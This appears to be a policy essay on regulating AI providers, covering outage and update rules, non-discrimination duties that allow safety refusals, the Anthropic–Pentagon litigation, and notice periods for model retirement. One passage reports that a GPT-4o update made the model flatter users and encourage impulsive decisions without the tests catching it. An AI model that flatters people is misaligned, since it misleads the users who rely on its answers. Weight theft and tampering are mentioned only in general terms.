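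Average uptime figures can also hide failures in individual models, so a bank needs the figure for the model it uses. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99 percent uptime for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, but warned that the figure combines all models, customer tiers and types of error. On 4 March, a scheduling system carried out a backlog of changes all at once and took several of the programs that run models out of service. Errors rose for half an hour, and OpenAI (2026) found that GPT-4o mini was the most affected of its major models.

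### Outages and shortages of capacity

On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and the API encountered errors over nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced them to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance system had removed network routes into and out of one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic defences against attack traffic blocked legitimate requests and caused a second wave of errors.

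OpenAI did not name the provider, so a customer with a second model could not tell whether both relied on the same network. A rule could require developers to map the suppliers, regions and login systems behind each model, and to share the map confidentially with regulators and critical customers. After an outage, an inspector could check whether the map included the connection that failed.

The second wave also shows why a regulator should stop the recovery clock only once the service has been stable for a set period, such as an hour. If the clock restarted at the first recovery, OpenAI could have met a four-hour limit even though its service was unreliable for almost seven hours.

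Spare capacity is harder to check than a map. On 19 July, maintenance took offline one copy of a database for ChatGPT's identity service. OpenAI (2026) explained that the remaining copies in the region could not handle the load and that the automatic system did not redirect enough traffic to other regions. Engineers started redirecting traffic by hand after 38 minutes. On 30 July, some conversations had too little processing capacity, and subscribers on several plans had errors for almost an hour and a half. OpenAI (2026) reported no effect on the public API. In another incident, OpenAI found that automatic retries had added to an overload of its login system.

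A capacity plan should therefore come with a test in which the provider simulates losing its largest region at the busiest time of day, including logins and retries, and shows that the remaining regions could carry its customers' critical work. Keeping enough spare computing power for every user would be very expensive, so the rule should cover only the uses that customers have declared critical.

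Some outages start with a change made by the provider. On 25 July, engineers at OpenAI withdrew a faulty configuration after 51 minutes. They also tried to block it, but the block failed because of a bug, and an automated system reinstalled the configuration an hour and a half later (OpenAI, 2026). A rule on changes should require the provider to test each one on a small share of traffic first, and to check that a withdrawn change stays withdrawn.

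### When the answers change

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse without taking it offline. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates one of the bugs from 5 August to 4 September.

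These bugs were in the systems that ran the models, so they would also have affected customers who used version pinning, which regulators might expect to prevent such problems. Pinning lets a customer stay on a fixed version of a model until the customer chooses to move. To catch such bugs, the provider has to keep testing the quality of the running service on every type of hardware it uses and through each route by which customers reach the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the routing bug peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud and affected under 0.0004 percent of requests through Google's.

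Pinning can also cover too little. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code, its programming tool, in March and April 2026. They lowered the quality of the tool's work while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, accidentally kept deleting earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The API was not affected. A pin should therefore fix the default settings, the built-in instructions and the handling of past conversation as well as the model. The provider should also disclose which model gave each answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the system that chose between its variants broke for part of a day, and VentureBeat quotes Sam Altman as saying this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

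Tests before release help, but they find only what the provider thought to look for. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Returning to the old version took about 24 hours. OpenAI would have complied with a rule that merely required testing, even though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery.

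Customers can test for the problems that matter to them with a regression test, which reruns a fixed set of cases after each change. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests for which the new version chooses a different outcome. If an update changed the decision on 300 of a bank's 10,000 test payments, the figure would be 3 percent. Comparing accuracy alone can miss these changes, because two versions that each judge 98 percent of payments correctly can still disagree on 4 percent of them if they make different mistakes. A high figure isn't necessarily bad, since the new decisions may be better, but the bank can inspect the payments whose decisions changed. The measure doesn't detect a worse explanation for the same decision, so the bank has to check explanations separately.

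*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers automatically block any update that fails such tests until someone has reviewed it. It cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. Blocking an update works only if the customer can stay on the old version in the meantime, which depends on pinning and advance notice. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. According to the Bank of England, members of the consortium that advises British regulators also complained of updates at short notice.

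A reasonable rule would require developers to give critical customers 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and let them test the new version during that time. Urgent safety fixes need an exception, because otherwise a customer who has pinned an older version could keep using a model with a dangerous flaw. Developers could use the exception only if they told customers when they made the fix and explained it afterwards.

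### Theft, tampering and shared mistakes

A thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) does not interrupt the service, but can study the model for weaknesses in private. Americans for Responsible Innovation also warns of attacks in which a model seems to perform well while malicious code spreads through the systems around it. Protecting the weights means limiting who can copy them, logging every access, and regularly comparing the running model's digital fingerprint with the approved version's. This comparison would reveal tampering after approval, but not false data that an attacker planted before training.

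Outside testers can check these protections by trying to break in. Goodwin notes that DORA already requires contracts for critical or important functions to cover the supplier's participation in such tests. Smaller customers could rely on one test that the developer commissions for all of them.

Shared mistakes are the hardest failure to write a rule for, because using a second provider may not prevent them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event will make any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that conclusions about whether models agree too much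 can change drastically with the baseline and with the models and questions compared.

A regulator therefore shouldn't set a maximum correlation. If a developer confirms a serious error for one customer, the regulator can require it to warn every other customer with a similar critical use, for example within a day. The regulator can also give several banks the same test cases and compare the results, which no single bank can do.

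### The arithmetic of backup

A service that is down 0.5 percent of the time, which is a realistic rate, loses about 44 hours a year. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46 percent uptime for the Claude API over the 90 days to 26 August, equivalent to about 47 hours of downtime a year. For the 90 days to 10 June, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17 percent, or about 73 hours of downtime a year.

If two services fail independently and each is down a fraction *p* of the time, both are down *p*² of the time. With *p* at 0.5 percent, that is 0.0025 percent, or 13 minutes a year. If both run on one cloud that is down a fraction *c* of the time, both are down *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*² of the time. Because *p*² is so small, even a small *c* accounts for most of that downtime. An unreliable switch between the services has a similar effect.

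| Arrangement | Time without any service in a year |
|---|---|
| One service, down 0.5% of the time | 44 hours |
| Two independent services, perfect switching | 13 minutes |
| The same two, but the switch fails one time in ten | 4.6 hours |
| Two services on a shared cloud that is down 0.1% of the time, perfect switching | 9 hours |

A bank that pays for a second model may therefore gain much less than it expects, and the dependency map matters as much as the second contract. It may also have to pay the second provider to reserve capacity in case many other customers switch at the same time.

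Annual totals are also a poor measure of the harm. Forty-four hours of downtime could be eleven four-hour outages, each long enough to make Halden's four banks hold payments, or more than 500 five-minute outages that the banks would barely notice. For critical uses, a limit on the length of each outage is more useful than an annual uptime target.

### Why the backup needs testing too

The table assumes that the second model can do the job. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that even a new version from the same provider can undermine tested performance and may require a fresh assessment or a notice to the regulator. Switching to a different provider's model is a bigger change, and the new model might hold many more legitimate payments.

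Halden's four banks each need three weeks to switch but can wait only four hours, so they have to test the backup before they need it and retest whenever either model changes. If each provider released a new version four times a year and every test took three weeks, a bank would spend 24 weeks a year testing. Pinning both models and updating each only once a year would cut that to six weeks, but the bank would be using older models.

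Some banks might do better with a backup that isn't a language model, such as an older set of fraud rules or staff who check only the largest payments. It would catch less fraud, but it would keep working if every model provider were down, and it would be less likely to repeat the models' mistakes.

### Dividing the work

Each part of the duty should fall on the company that can carry it out. Suppose a bank uses a model through Amazon or Google to screen payments. Only the bank knows what it uses the model for, only the developer knows that an update is coming, and the host controls the servers.

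| Rule | Model developer | Cloud host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | Lists the suppliers behind each model | Discloses shared networks and regions | Checks whether its backup relies on any of them |
| Capacity and recovery | Tests its own API and login systems | Tests the loss of a region at peak load | States how long each critical use can wait |
| Updates | Gives notice, offers pinning and tests quality | Passes on the notice and keeps to the pinned version | Runs regression tests on critical uses |
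| Model weights | Protects them and supplies the fingerprint | Protects its copy and checks the fingerprint | Protects its access keys |
| Incident reports | Explains faults in the model or API | Explains faults in the servers or network | Reports which critical uses stopped |

A developer that runs its own servers would also have the host's duties, as would a hospital that runs an open-weight model on its premises. The developer's duties need to include providing a single contact for complaints. Otherwise, a bank that gets strange answers from a model it uses through Amazon could spend days finding out whether Amazon or the developer should investigate.

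Incident reports need common measurements. After the outage of 19 July 2026, the OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) counted more than 250 complaints, and OpenAI wrote that the outage affected "some" users. Neither shows what share of requests failed. Anthropic's figure of 16 percent in the worst hour is much more useful. Providers should report that share for each model, when the failure began, when they noticed it, and when they will finish each repair. They could also use the same categories for causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Separate reviewers mostly agreed on the category, so a regulator could compare such reports across companies.

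### Exercises on the critical use

A provider can have every required safeguard and still leave a critical use unprotected. OpenAI had spare database capacity on 19 July, but not enough. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning got past several code reviews and automated tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour.

Halden could pass its exercise by restoring its chatbot in twenty minutes, even if none of the four banks had ever moved its fraud checks to a backup. British rules already require a designated company to hold exercises with a sample of its financial customers. For an AI model, those exercises should test the functions that customers have declared critical, and all four banks should switch to the backup at the same time to see whether it can handle them all. The exercises should also include a deliberate shutdown, because members of the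 British consortium warned that a "kill switch" for a faulty AI system could hold up payments.

After each exercise, the banks would record how long the switch took and which versions of the two models they used. If either model later changed, the supervisor would treat the fraud checks as untested.

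## Writing a non-discrimination duty that still allows safety refusals

Halden's four British banks can keep a second model ready only if another developer agrees to sell them one. Resilience rules don't oblige any developer to sell, but a duty of non-discrimination might. That duty is hard to write because a rule that stops a developer from refusing a competitor could also stop it from refusing a fraudster.

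### The AI Neutrality proposal

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, January 2026) contains a draft statute for this purpose. Its main rule, which borrows the language of section 202 of the Communications Act, would bar model providers from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated customers" in price, speed, reliability, request limits, or available model versions. Providers could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably.

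The draft rule counts the provider's own applications as customers, along with companies linked to the provider by investment or partnership. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, so OpenAI has a reason to serve Harvey better than other legal software start-ups. The rule would prohibit OpenAI from doing so.

The draft also prohibits some practices outright. A provider could not:

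- bundle a model with a product that the model does not need;
- favour its own applications or affiliates when computing power is scarce;
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once;
- use an application's confidential business information to compete with it;
- make access depend on any of these practices.

Providers would have to publish their prices, their policies on refusing service, and how they decide whose requests come first. Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to enact the rule, because a Federal Trade Commission regulation would lead to litigation, while antitrust suits would have to proceed one developer at a time. They leave open who would enforce it.

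The exceptions need more work. A provider would not have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on certain government lists, and it could obey other laws and court orders. The security exception, read literally, provides only that the statute does not require a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". It is clearly meant to let a provider refuse service to protect against such activity, and a redraft could easily fix this.

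Even then, the exception would not cover a customer who is honest but reckless. Suppose a manufacturer wants a model to control the valves in a chemical plant without supervision, and no law forbids it. If the developer knows that the model sometimes misreads instruments, it would have to rely on the words "unreasonable" and "similarly situated" to justify refusing, and the draft does not define them.

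The draft also sets no minimum size for providers, and its definition of a foundation model is broad enough to include a spam filter sold by a two-person company. A legislature could limit the duty to designated providers, or to those whose customers have no comparable alternative.

### Windsurf

The main example in *AI Neutrality* is Windsurf, a tool that uses AI models to write and review software. Its default model was a version of Claude that Windsurf had adapted. By April 2025 Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. On 5 May, the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal.

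Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end Windsurf's API access to Claude 3 Sonnet models. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". On 5 June, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave a different reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, also competed with Windsurf.

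OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and a coding company called Cognition bought the rest in July. Windsurf later offered Claude again.

Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have prevented the cut-off. They are probably right about the reason Kaplan gave, because answering a question costs Anthropic the same whoever owns the customer. Anthropic could have argued that Windsurf was different from other customers because OpenAI might use Claude's answers to train its own models. A contract term forbidding this, backed by audits, would have been a narrower solution than the cut-off. The capacity explanation is harder to assess without Anthropic's records.

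In January 2026, press reports suggested that Anthropic had also restricted the use of Claude by Elon Musk's company xAI, which reached the model through the coding tool Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic. A duty that protected only direct customers would not cover this case, so the duty should also protect people and companies that use a model through someone else's product.

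### Deciding when two customers differ

The first step in the FCC's test for telephone discrimination is to decide whether two services are alike, but two API customers may send identical requests for very different purposes. A request to find flaws in a program could come from the company that wrote it or from someone planning to break into it. A provider therefore has to consider who the customer is and what they are doing, which gives it a lot of room to invent distinctions. If it invented enough of them, no two customers would be similarly situated and the duty would not constrain it.

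A workable rule would let a provider treat customers differently only for reasons that affect its costs or the risk of harm to other people, such as large orders, a history of fraud or weak identity checks. Competing with the provider or criticising it would not be a valid reason, and a customer's ownership would matter only if it created a real risk.

A regulator can then compare the refusal with how the provider treats its own products. If Halden bars other companies' coding tools from searching for security flaws but lets its own tool do so, danger is probably not the reason. But if Halden's tool has a safeguard that the others lack, Halden should describe it and allow the same searches by any company that builds an equivalent.

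### Five reasons for a refusal

| Reason | Evidence a regulator could require | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial rivalry | Internal messages about the decision, its timing, and the service given to comparable customers | Prohibit the refusal |
| Scarce capacity | Load records, a rationing plan written beforehand, and what the provider's own products received | Allow temporary cuts that everyone shares |
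| Legal sanctions | The order or list entry, and proof that it covers this customer | Allow the refusal for as long as the law requires it |
| Unsafe use | Test results, records of misuse, the customer's safeguards, and why a narrower limit would fail | Allow the refusal if the provider applies the same standard to itself |
| Disagreement with the customer's purpose | A policy published before the dispute, and its application to other customers | Allow limits on uses, but not on particular customers |

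A provider can easily blame limited capacity for refusing competitors, because the claim is often partly true. Suppose Halden can answer 90 million requests an hour but demand is 100 million, including 20 million from its own coding tool and 10 million from competing coding tools. Halden could resolve the shortage by cutting everyone by 10 percent or by cutting off the competitors entirely. Load records would prove the shortage in either case, so the regulator also needs to see how Halden allocated the cuts. A rationing plan could put critical uses such as the banks' fraud checks first, as long as Halden wrote it before the shortage.

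Sanctions are usually the simplest case. If the government wants an order kept secret, the provider can show it to the regulator in confidence.

The duty should give providers more discretion over safety refusals, because a provider may have to act before it has proof. But a blanket filter can block people with good reasons to ask. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to enable suitable use. When a provider refuses service altogether, a regulator should ask whether it first considered a similar solution, such as checking the customer's identity or restricting one function.

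Disagreement with a customer's purpose is a matter of values, so test results can't settle it. A provider that doesn't want its model to write political advertising could reasonably refuse that work for every campaign, but refusing it for only one party would be the kind of discrimination this duty exists to prevent.

Many refusals will have more than one reason, as Anthropic's refusal of Windsurf apparently did. If the provider competes with the customer, it should have to show that it would have made the same decision without the rivalry. Parler survived five weeks offline, but a small company might not, so a regulator could require the provider to keep serving the customer during a short review. The exception would be urgent security threats, where the provider would refuse first and justify itself afterwards.

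### Releasing a model to selected defenders

Restricted releases are a harder test of a non-discrimination duty, because the provider deliberately treats customers differently from the start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the project as part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave access to government partners. The order cites reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

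A safety exception should allow this kind of release, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. But the danger justifies only a limit on access, and Anthropic would still have to justify its choice of defenders. Under a neutrality rule, it would have to provide criteria for choosing them and an appeal for those left out, neither of which appears in the court's account of the project.

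Suppose the applicants include a large cloud company and a small volunteer group that maintains encryption software used in hospitals. The cloud company may be better at keeping the model secure, while the volunteers may have more urgent flaws to fix. Fair criteria would include how many people depend on the applicant's software, whether the applicant can repair the flaws the model finds, and how well it can protect its access, but not how much it spends with Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in Anthropic, so a regulator should also check that companies without a stake can apply on the same terms.

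If Anthropic turns down a defender, it should give a reason within days and let someone outside the company review the decision. CISA could do the review, since it already works with companies in critical sectors. If giving a small group direct access is too risky, Anthropic could run the model on the group's code and hand over the results. The restriction should also expire unless Anthropic can justify renewing it, because restricting access protects less once other developers sell models with similar abilities.

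Anthropic would have to keep some of its reasoning confidential, since a detailed list of its security checks would help an impostor pass them. It could publish the general criteria and show the rest to the reviewer.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for government work was looser than the commercial one. It permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

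That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

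On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over production needed for national defence. This would have been a form of compulsory service, though only for the government. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

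The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

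### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. A federal district court in California heard the challenge under section 3252, a procurement law from the early 2010s. The challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had given that court exclusive power to review exclusions under the act.

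| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does a hostile motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | The government had to give it beforehand | Notice afterwards was enough |
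| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also found that section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Each new version had to pass the Pentagon's tests before use. The D.C. Circuit thought the danger came from those new versions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. Both findings can be true because Anthropic could not have disabled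 Claude during an operation, but it could have delivered a successor that refused more requests, and the Pentagon's tests might have missed some of the changes.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a two-to-one decision, the D.C. Circuit interpreted a statute covering the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to deny its use. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, concluded from "sabotage" and other words beside it that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Her reading is more convincing, because the majority's would make an openly stated limit in a contract a national security risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*,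 similarly faults the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the two outcomes can coexist. The rulings conflict more directly on motive, because Lin found retaliation for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion.

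Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in effect for now.

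### May an embedded supplier refuse lawful uses?

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic control. Voters can remove a president who misuses military power, and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers can remove the head of an AI company. Hegseth said a supplier should never hold "veto power" over the Pentagon. This problem grows once staff have built their work around a model, because a supplier that objects to a new use then has much more influence than it had before the contract. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and a Pentagon official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

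But a supplier may know better than its customer where a product fails. Few people would want a manufacturer to certify a parachute for a use it had found unsafe, even if the use was lawful. The Pentagon knew about both limits before it asked Anthropic to remove them, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Amodei had also offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

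Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare rested mainly on concerns about reliability, so a regulator could ask the company for test results. Its limit on surveillance also rested on a view about what governments should be able to do, which makes it partly a disagreement with the customer's purpose.

Even if the proposal in *AI Neutrality* were law, it would not clearly have required Anthropic to drop either limit. If the company refused to sell Claude to anyone for those uses, it was not treating the Pentagon worse than a similarly situated customer. Judge Brewer's duty of equal treatment in the St. Louis telephone case was restricted in the same way. To make Anthropic support every lawful use, Congress would need to impose a broader duty to serve.

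Lawmakers should be reluctant to create a non-discrimination duty while the Pentagon can buy from others. A supplier should be able to set limits before the sale if it states them openly and applies them consistently. The Pentagon has a stronger complaint when a supplier adds limits after the Pentagon has come to depend on the product. Requiring notice and an orderly exit would deal with much of that problem without forcing a developer to support a use it considers dangerous.

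The government could also depend less on developers by running models itself. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights can use it on its own terms. But the Pentagon already had copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off. It still needed Anthropic for the next version, and an open-weight developer can also stop publishing new versions. Holding the weights would help more if the government could train later versions itself.

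### Access and speech

In the United States, a developer could challenge a non-discrimination duty on free speech grounds. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court held that choosing and arranging posts in a main feed is expressive, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve the balance of views it prefers. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined how the laws applied to other services, such as direct messaging.

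A developer makes similar choices when it trains a model to answer some questions and refuse others. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the resulting answers and refusals. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wrote separately that the First Amendment analysis might change if a platform let an AI tool decide which posts to remove, because a person might not have made the expressive choice.

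A duty to give customers equal access is easier to defend than a duty to change what the model writes. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal funds from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members, but the Court reasoned that they could host recruiters without endorsing it. Halden could also sell API access to a company it dislikes without endorsing that company's product.

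The comparison is limited because a law school doesn't write the recruiters' speeches, whereas Halden's model writes text for each customer. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites expressing a message she opposed. A developer could argue that an order to write a particular customer's advertising is closer to that case.

Congress can reduce the risk by requiring a provider to offer similarly situated customers the same model at the same price and speed, without requiring it to produce any particular answer. If the model refused all requests to write campaign advertising, a customer could not demand an exception. If Halden secretly gave one company a worse version of the model, that company could complain about access without asking a court to judge the content of the model's answers. Some constitutional doubt would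 remain, particularly when a provider refuses a customer because of the customer's message.

### Separating models from applications

Instead of policing refusals, a legislature could forbid model developers from owning applications that compete with their customers. Anthropic, for example, would have to sell Claude Code or spin it off. This approach, called structural separation, removes a motive for discrimination, so a regulator has less need to search internal messages for evidence of that motive. Vipra and Korinek consider break-ups and limits on vertical integration as ways to keep a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them.

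Separation would have solved only part of Windsurf's problem. Without Claude Code, Anthropic would still have competed with OpenAI in models, and Kaplan's stated objection was to selling Claude to OpenAI. A separated company could still face a real shortage of computing power or have to choose which defenders to admit to a restricted release. The Pentagon dispute did not involve a competing application.

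It would also be hard to draw the line between model and application. A model that can run code and use other software already does much of what a coding tool does. Legislators might stop developers from improving their models if they treated those abilities as applications, but if they treated them as part of the model, developers could keep competing with their customers by describing rival products as model features.

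A milder version would follow the FCC's Second Computer Inquiry, which made AT&T run its enhanced services through a separate subsidiary. Anthropic could keep Claude Code as a subsidiary that buys access through the same API, and at the same published prices, as competing coding tools. Its staff would have no access to those competitors' confidential data. Anthropic could still cover the subsidiary's losses, so equal prices would not guarantee equal competition. But the regulator would have a record of the prices Claude Code paid and the API response times it received, to compare with those of a competitor such as Windsurf.

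## Writing a continuity duty: withdrawal, retirement and insolvency

A provider that retires a model for every customer on the same day treats them all equally, so a duty of equal treatment does not help a hospital that depends on the model. A continuity duty could help, but it has to deal with four different ways the service can end.

| Ending | What customers lose | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
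| The provider retires a model | One model, usually with a newer one on offer | A minimum notice period, longer for critical uses |
| The provider leaves a country or industry | All its models, including the newer ones | Longer notice and a review of the alternatives |
| The provider becomes insolvent | Everything, perhaps within days | An administrator with money to keep critical services running |
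| The model is dangerous | One model, at once | Immediate suspension, with reasons and review afterwards |

### Notice periods today

Providers set their own notice periods. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models. It may give only about two weeks for previews, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models. Amazon's Bedrock service hosts models from many developers. For models launched there since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most and 45 days for the rest.

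A company can shorten these periods whenever it likes. In the autumn of 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice, and at each launch it said the model would stay available until a specific date at least a year away (Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*). Since December 2025, it has given 60 to 62 days' notice of every retirement it has announced. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave its API three months later. A customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum that this was less than the required notice. The complaint looks justified, because neither model is a preview or an obvious specialised variant, and OpenAI cites no safety concern in its schedule.

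Chatbot subscribers get less notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) told ChatGPT users that it would retire GPT-4o in 15 days. It had first withdrawn the model when it launched GPT-5, but restored it after some subscribers said they needed more time to adjust. Treating chatbots as products is probably enough for these customers, because they can cancel and try another.

Anthropic also promises, in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least the company's lifetime. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Preserving the weights allows Anthropic to bring a model back but does not oblige it to, so customers still have to move to another model before the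 retirement date.

### A hospital with 60 days

Suppose a hospital system uses Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise patient records and needs six months to validate a replacement, because clinicians in every department have to compare the new summaries with the underlying notes. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 and recommended Opus 5.5 instead. If the hospital began validation on the day of the announcement, it would finish around 23 May, four months after the retirement. Until then, it would have to do without summaries or use a model it had not finished checking.

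Longer notice would close that gap, but the hospital would soon face another. Anthropic may retire Opus 5.5 as early as 22 September 2027, so the hospital can count on only four months' use of a model that took six months to validate. If a provider guarantees a model for *L* months after launch, a customer that starts validating it on launch day and takes *V* months can count on *L* − *V* months of use. With six months of validation, a one-year guarantee leaves six months of use and a two-year guarantee leaves eighteen.

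Longer guarantees are expensive because the provider has to run more models at once. A provider that launches a model every three months runs four at a time if it keeps each for a year, and eight if it keeps each for two. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves. Most customers would gain little from a longer guarantee because they move to newer models anyway.

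A cheaper rule would require six months' notice for every generally available model and up to twelve for critical uses that take longer to validate. Twelve months would cover the hospital and the 150 European banks that need nine months to replace Halden's model. The provider could charge these customers for the servers it keeps running and ask for records of their last validation to check that they need the extra time. OpenAI already says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

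The rule should also cover cloud hosts. On Bedrock, a customer who goes 15 days without using a model that is due for retirement may lose access to it. A hospital that kept such a model only as a backup would have to send it regular test requests.

### What telephone law adds

A telephone company seeking permission under section 214 of the Communications Act to discontinue a service notifies its customers and applies to the FCC, which publishes the application. Customers then have 15 days to object, and approval is automatic on the 31st day unless the FCC intervenes. The FCC's *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026) extends this timetable to dominant carriers, which had faced a 60-day wait. The FCC postponed this change until a later announcement, according to the Federal Register's summary of the order.

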